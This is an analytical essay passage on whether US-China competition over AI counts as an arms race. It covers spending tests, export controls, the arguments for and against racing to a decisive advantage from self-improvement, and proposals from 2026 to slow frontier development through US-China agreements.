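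The test is even harder to apply to China, because outside analysts think it spends considerably more on defence than it reports, and its published budget doesn't show how much goes to AI or drones. The official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. On the available numbers, the two countries don't meet Wallace's definition, though they are closer to it than one would expect from Scharre's 0.7 percent, mostly because of spending on ordinary weapons.

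### Arms races inside a general-purpose technology

The main objection to the general-purpose technology argument is that countries can have an arms race over the military uses of such a technology. Steam power was a general-purpose technology that drove mills, pumps and railways, as well as the battleships of the Anglo-German naval race. Britain and Germany were in an arms race even though most steam engines were in factories. Comparing AI to electricity shows that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but armies may still be racing to build the parts of AI they can use.

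Elsa Kania, who had objected to the phrase in 2018, came close to this point at the same hearing as Toner. According to Air Force Times (2019), she told the commission that AI, as a general-purpose technology, was improving many weapon systems at once, which made its effects on safety and stability hard to judge. Her observation weakens any test that depends on counting. The British could count German battleships under construction, but an army that adds better targeting software to a missile it already owns may become much more dangerous without buying anything a rival can see.

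Spending totals can fail to reveal such a race even when the money is public. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the special bill failed, the department might pay for its drones by making trade-offs against expensive traditional weapons (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). If two rivals both did this, each could build autonomous weapons as fast as its factories allowed without raising its total budget, and Wallace's test would show nothing unusual.

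The spending test also misses commercial development. Companies pay to train the models that British and American government testers now examine for hacking ability, and they sell the same models to office workers, so none of the training cost appears in a defence budget. Scharre was right that most investment of this kind is not in weapons, but it can still produce abilities that a military wants, and who paid for them should make no difference to a rival military.

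So the objection succeeds against the short form of the argument, that AI can't be the subject of an arms race because it isn't a weapon. It is much weaker against what Toner told the commission, which was that broad restrictions have serious drawbacks as a way to deal with the military part of AI. That would remain true even if two armies were racing to build drone swarms, because the better response would be agreements or controls on the swarms themselves.

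### Scharre's own worries

Scharre thought military AI could be dangerous even without an arms race. He considered "security dilemma" the more accurate term, since states can make one another less secure without spending unusual sums. His example was poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas increased the suffering on both sides and gave neither a great advantage.

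Scharre's main concern about AI was speed. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rival may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines make bad decisions. Robert Work had asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors turned to "Terminators" that were quicker than human-machine teams. Each step would be sensible for the country that took it, yet together they could leave commanders unable to limit or end a war. Scharre compared this to high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators can make stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator has similar authority over states.

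He was willing to call this an arms race in the biologist's sense, in which predators and prey both become faster and neither gets ahead. This was a considerable concession, since his article has "Debunking" in its title. His dispute with people who speak of an AI arms race is then partly about which discipline's definition to use. The choice matters in practice because the military definition directs attention to who is spending more, while the biological one directs it to a danger that both sides share.

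Scharre also worried that armies would field AI systems before testing them properly. "Beyond the AI Arms Race" had given the same warning without an example, and Scharre supplied one from before the age of machine learning. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 of the 30.

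The V-22 case shows that a military will skip tests on a machine that carries its own people. It is weaker evidence that rivalry makes militaries do so, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Scharre inferred, plausibly, that fear of falling behind would add to existing pressures. He therefore wanted governments to spend more on testing, be open about how they test, and stop claiming that they are in an AI arms race.

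## The race as American policy and the dispute over it, 2022 to 2026

The framing that Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding had warned against became American policy in stages, under presidents of both parties. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT came out a month later. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many officials then came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would arrive soon and suddenly. They also thought that whoever built it first would gain a decisive advantage, meaning lasting dominance over all rivals.

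In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had heard Toner and Ding in 2019, urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, so the commission was comparing AI to a weapon rather than to electricity.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and begins by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, later admitted in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* that he didn't love the title. He thinks "race" is a poor metaphor because nobody knows where AI is heading. He would rather call it an "unbounded, multi-dimensional, technological, scientific, and economic competition", but that is too long for a title. Ball was confident that the officials concerned understood the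 subtleties, but readers in Beijing had only the text to go by.

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 13 January (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026), replacing what Mayer Brown (2026) describes as a "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review. The next day Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips, hours after a House committee finished a hearing on "Winning the AI Race Against the Chinese Communist Party".

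China bought few of the chips. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Chinese government made companies seek approval first, and remarks by the American commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had sold none by the spring. In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on renting American chips through data centres in third countries. Data-centre operators that serve companies from China must now identify their end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

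These reversals were possible because officials disagreed about what winning meant. If winning means building AGI first, the United States should keep its best chips away from China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thought it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and by that standard the United States gains a little when a Chinese company uses Nvidia's chips.

Some of this was consistent with the authors' advice, since Toner had accepted narrow controls in 2019. But Graylin, a technology executive, complains that the restrictions have spread from chips to chip-design software, memory, chemicals and AI models. The call for a Manhattan Project and the plan's talk of dominance are much closer to what the 2018 essay warned against.

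The essay also warned against fielding accident-prone weapons too early, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth has since come close to making such haste a policy. He ordered the military to build AI into a variety of its systems, citing the race as his reason. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote his view in that order that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people want.

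Companies with something to sell helped spread the idea of an AI race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

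Transformer, which reported all of this, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. There were also commercial interests on both sides of the dispute, since Nvidia wanted to sell to China and called export controls "misguided". The companies' motives are a good reason to check their claims about China, but don't make those claims false.

### The case for being first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. He thought a lead of one to three years in the resulting superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991.

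Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a matching strategy that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by scaling up quickly and keeping key chips from its rivals. Countries that sided with it would share the economic benefits, and those that refused would face a stronger military. In January 2025 he argued that a temporary lead might be enough because AI systems can help make smarter ones, so the lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

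Amodei's company, Anthropic, still argues along these lines. In a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, it wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Chhabra (2025), who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In January 2026 Amodei likened selling AI chips to China to giving North Korea nuclear weapons, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

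The argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which speed it up further. Suppose AI ability doubles every year and the United States is six months ahead. Its systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as China's. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has a single scale of AI ability, but they show how a lead of the same length can become more important.

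The comparison with electricity fails here because generators didn't design better generators, so a country that electrified ten years late could buy modern equipment and catch up. Self-improvement in AI is also no longer hypothetical. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

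### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, reply that the AI race has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but a breakthrough in AI only leads to more competition. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. People who talk of winning should say which of these they mean.

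Aschenbrenner's argument, though, requires only a period in which one side could disarm the other, not a finish line. A few months would probably not be enough. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI hacker could reach. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work, and he cites reports that planners of the recent operations in Iran used one that was 20 months old. A military that takes that long to adopt new models would waste a six-month lead. Hacking is the main exception, since a model that can break into networks is useful almost as soon as its training ends.

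Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge about AI leaks too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed, and competitors moved their researchers onto it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also copy a model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

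Four months is quick, but OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, before R1 appeared. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, so leaks have kept the contest close without ending the American lead. Both kinds of leak require the leader to release something. A company that used its best model only to build the next one would give its rivals nothing to copy and no proof that a new method worked. The rivals would have to rely on spying, though Arbel and Tokson think the companies' defences are often too weak to prevent it.

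Arbel and Tokson raise two counterexamples themselves. Countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. They set these aside because both depend on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn on the job, while AI spreads through papers, online access and researchers who change employers. But the most advanced AI chips depend on this kind of lithography, so the second counterexample is part of AI's own supply chain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought in November that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent is right, the lithography example supports Amodei's wish to restrict chips but not his wish to scale up models quickly, because knowledge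 about models does leak.

The hardest question is whether self-improvement will keep accelerating. It will do so only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the next one is harder to find. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, since returns to technology usually diminish. Each equal gain in model performance takes about the same multiple of computing power, so every step costs more than the last. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow everyone down in the end, and China builds power stations very quickly. (They write that in 2024 it added more capacity than the whole American grid has. The true figure was about a third of the American grid, which is still enormous.)

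They published in May, before the acceleration that Amodei describes. A few months of faster progress don't show how long it will last, but they weaken the argument based on what usually happens. Diminishing returns would also do little to reassure a country that fell behind before they set in. The evidence so far neither proves nor refutes the decisive-advantage argument, whose weakest step is the one from a better model to military domination. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questioned Amodei directly about that step and thought he had asserted it without demonstrating it.

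### Whether China is in the same race

In January 2026 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that the United States and China were on different paths and that neither could dominate. Ball describes the difference in much the same way. American companies have bet on ever more computing power and on AGI, while China concentrates on robots, cheap open models that follow closely behind the American ones, and getting businesses to use existing AI.

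Chinese policy documents mostly support this. The government's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The shortage of chips also helps explain why China has chosen a cheaper path. It might choose differently if it had more chips or became more alarmed. Ball thinks such a change would make the world much more dangerous, and that talk of using AGI to found an American-led order makes the change more likely.

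Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the contest into five races, including one to spread AI through the economy and a "race to the bottom" on safety. Kahl and Mitre still wanted strict export controls, along with narrow cooperation with China on accidents.

Graylin goes further and uses the stag hunt, a game theory model in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collects hares, which is the worst position to be in. But the model assumes that nobody can catch the stag alone, and Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could. The comparison therefore helps only readers who already reject the decisive-advantage thesis.

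### Whether the framing feeds itself

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces a Cambridge anthology whose contributors worry less about whether the framing is accurate than about whether it will be self-fulfilling. Verity Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, but thinks talk of an arms race encourages nationalism and discourages cooperation. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows how domestic pressures can drive arms races as much as real need does. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Diane Coyle suggests that companies are fighting for market share and people mistake this for a fight between nations. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can itself create a security dilemma.

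The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the 2025 plan came out, and a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The anthology predicts this kind of effect. But the United States was also restricting chip exports at the time, and it is hard to separate the harm done by the word "race" from that done by the restrictions. China might have reacted in much the same way even if officials had justified the export controls in the mildest language.

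### What Toner, Ding and Zwetsloot say now

In 2023 Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding returned to *Foreign Affairs* with *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They argued that fear of China was a bad reason not to regulate AI, because Chinese language models were years behind and relied heavily on foreign research. The gap has since shrunk to months, which weakens that part of the argument. Their point that China regulates its own AI companies heavily has held up better, and Graylin uses it against the claim that American rules would simply hand China the lead.

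Toner took a more detached view of the rivalry in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. "The competition was never about AI", she said. In her account, security officials had organised their work around competing with China in general, and when people in the AI field explained why AI was not a race, the officials found it irrelevant. This is a serious problem for the case against the framing, including her own part in it, because correcting the description of AI may not change what governments do. She also thought AI companies now used the rivalry to justify everything from faster data centre permits to lighter regulation.

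She expected China's ageing population and economic troubles to cool the rivalry eventually. She didn't rule out a sudden takeoff in AI, but she thought it less likely than many in her field did, because systems that are very good at some tasks remain poor at others.

Ding is more dismissive of the case for hurrying. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he mocked the company for moving the critical year from 2026 to 2028, and wrote that people had been telling him since 2017 that AGI was two years away. He also doubts the Anthropic paper's assumption that new abilities would spread through an economy or an army almost at once. This second objection is the better one, and it follows from his work on how slowly general-purpose technologies spread. The first is weaker because earlier wrong predictions don't prove that the next one is wrong, particularly now that AI is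 speeding up its own development.

Zwetsloot runs the organisation behind the Horizon Fellowship, which placed people with AI expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden years. Transformer's account of the funders and institutes that shaped the administration's thinking mentions both the fellowship and CSET, where several people involved in the 2022 export controls had worked. "Beyond the AI Arms Race" criticised the race framing, but two of its writers also helped to build the institutions from which Washington drew its expertise on China and AI.

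### Slowing down with a rival close behind

By autumn 2026 the debate had shifted from how to win the race to whether to slow down. Amodei, who had wanted democracies to scale quickly, now wanted them to improve their models more slowly. In September he proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. He also asked Washington to keep blocking sales of powerful chips to China.

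Critics on both sides objected. Leavy (2026) made the usual American objection in his headline, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". One Chinese commentator complained, accurately, that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

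In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) ruled out a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could be used to help build the next one.

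If the best Chinese model is three months behind, one such wait could use up the American lead, provided that Chinese laboratories kept working at full speed. If it is six to eight months behind, using up the lead could take two to four waits. Each wait would probably shorten the lead by less than its full length, because Chinese laboratories learn from American releases and would have less to learn from during a wait. Arbel and Tokson's point about leaks therefore also supports the case for slowing down.

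A lead of months is also a poor reason to race. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while two years might. A country that can't safely race ahead or stop for long on its own has a strong interest in an agreement, and so does the country just behind it. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently second. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Amodei's combination of slower progress and continued chip controls looks to Beijing very much like a deal that would keep China second.

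The United States and China nevertheless agreed at a summit in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. On 20 November, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He described no way of checking this, but said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

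Trump has not accepted a general slowdown. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Earlier that month, Reuters reported a softer remark by Trump, who said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Read literally, this would allow substantial restrictions on AI, since a country a few months ahead could lose its whole lead without falling far behind. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
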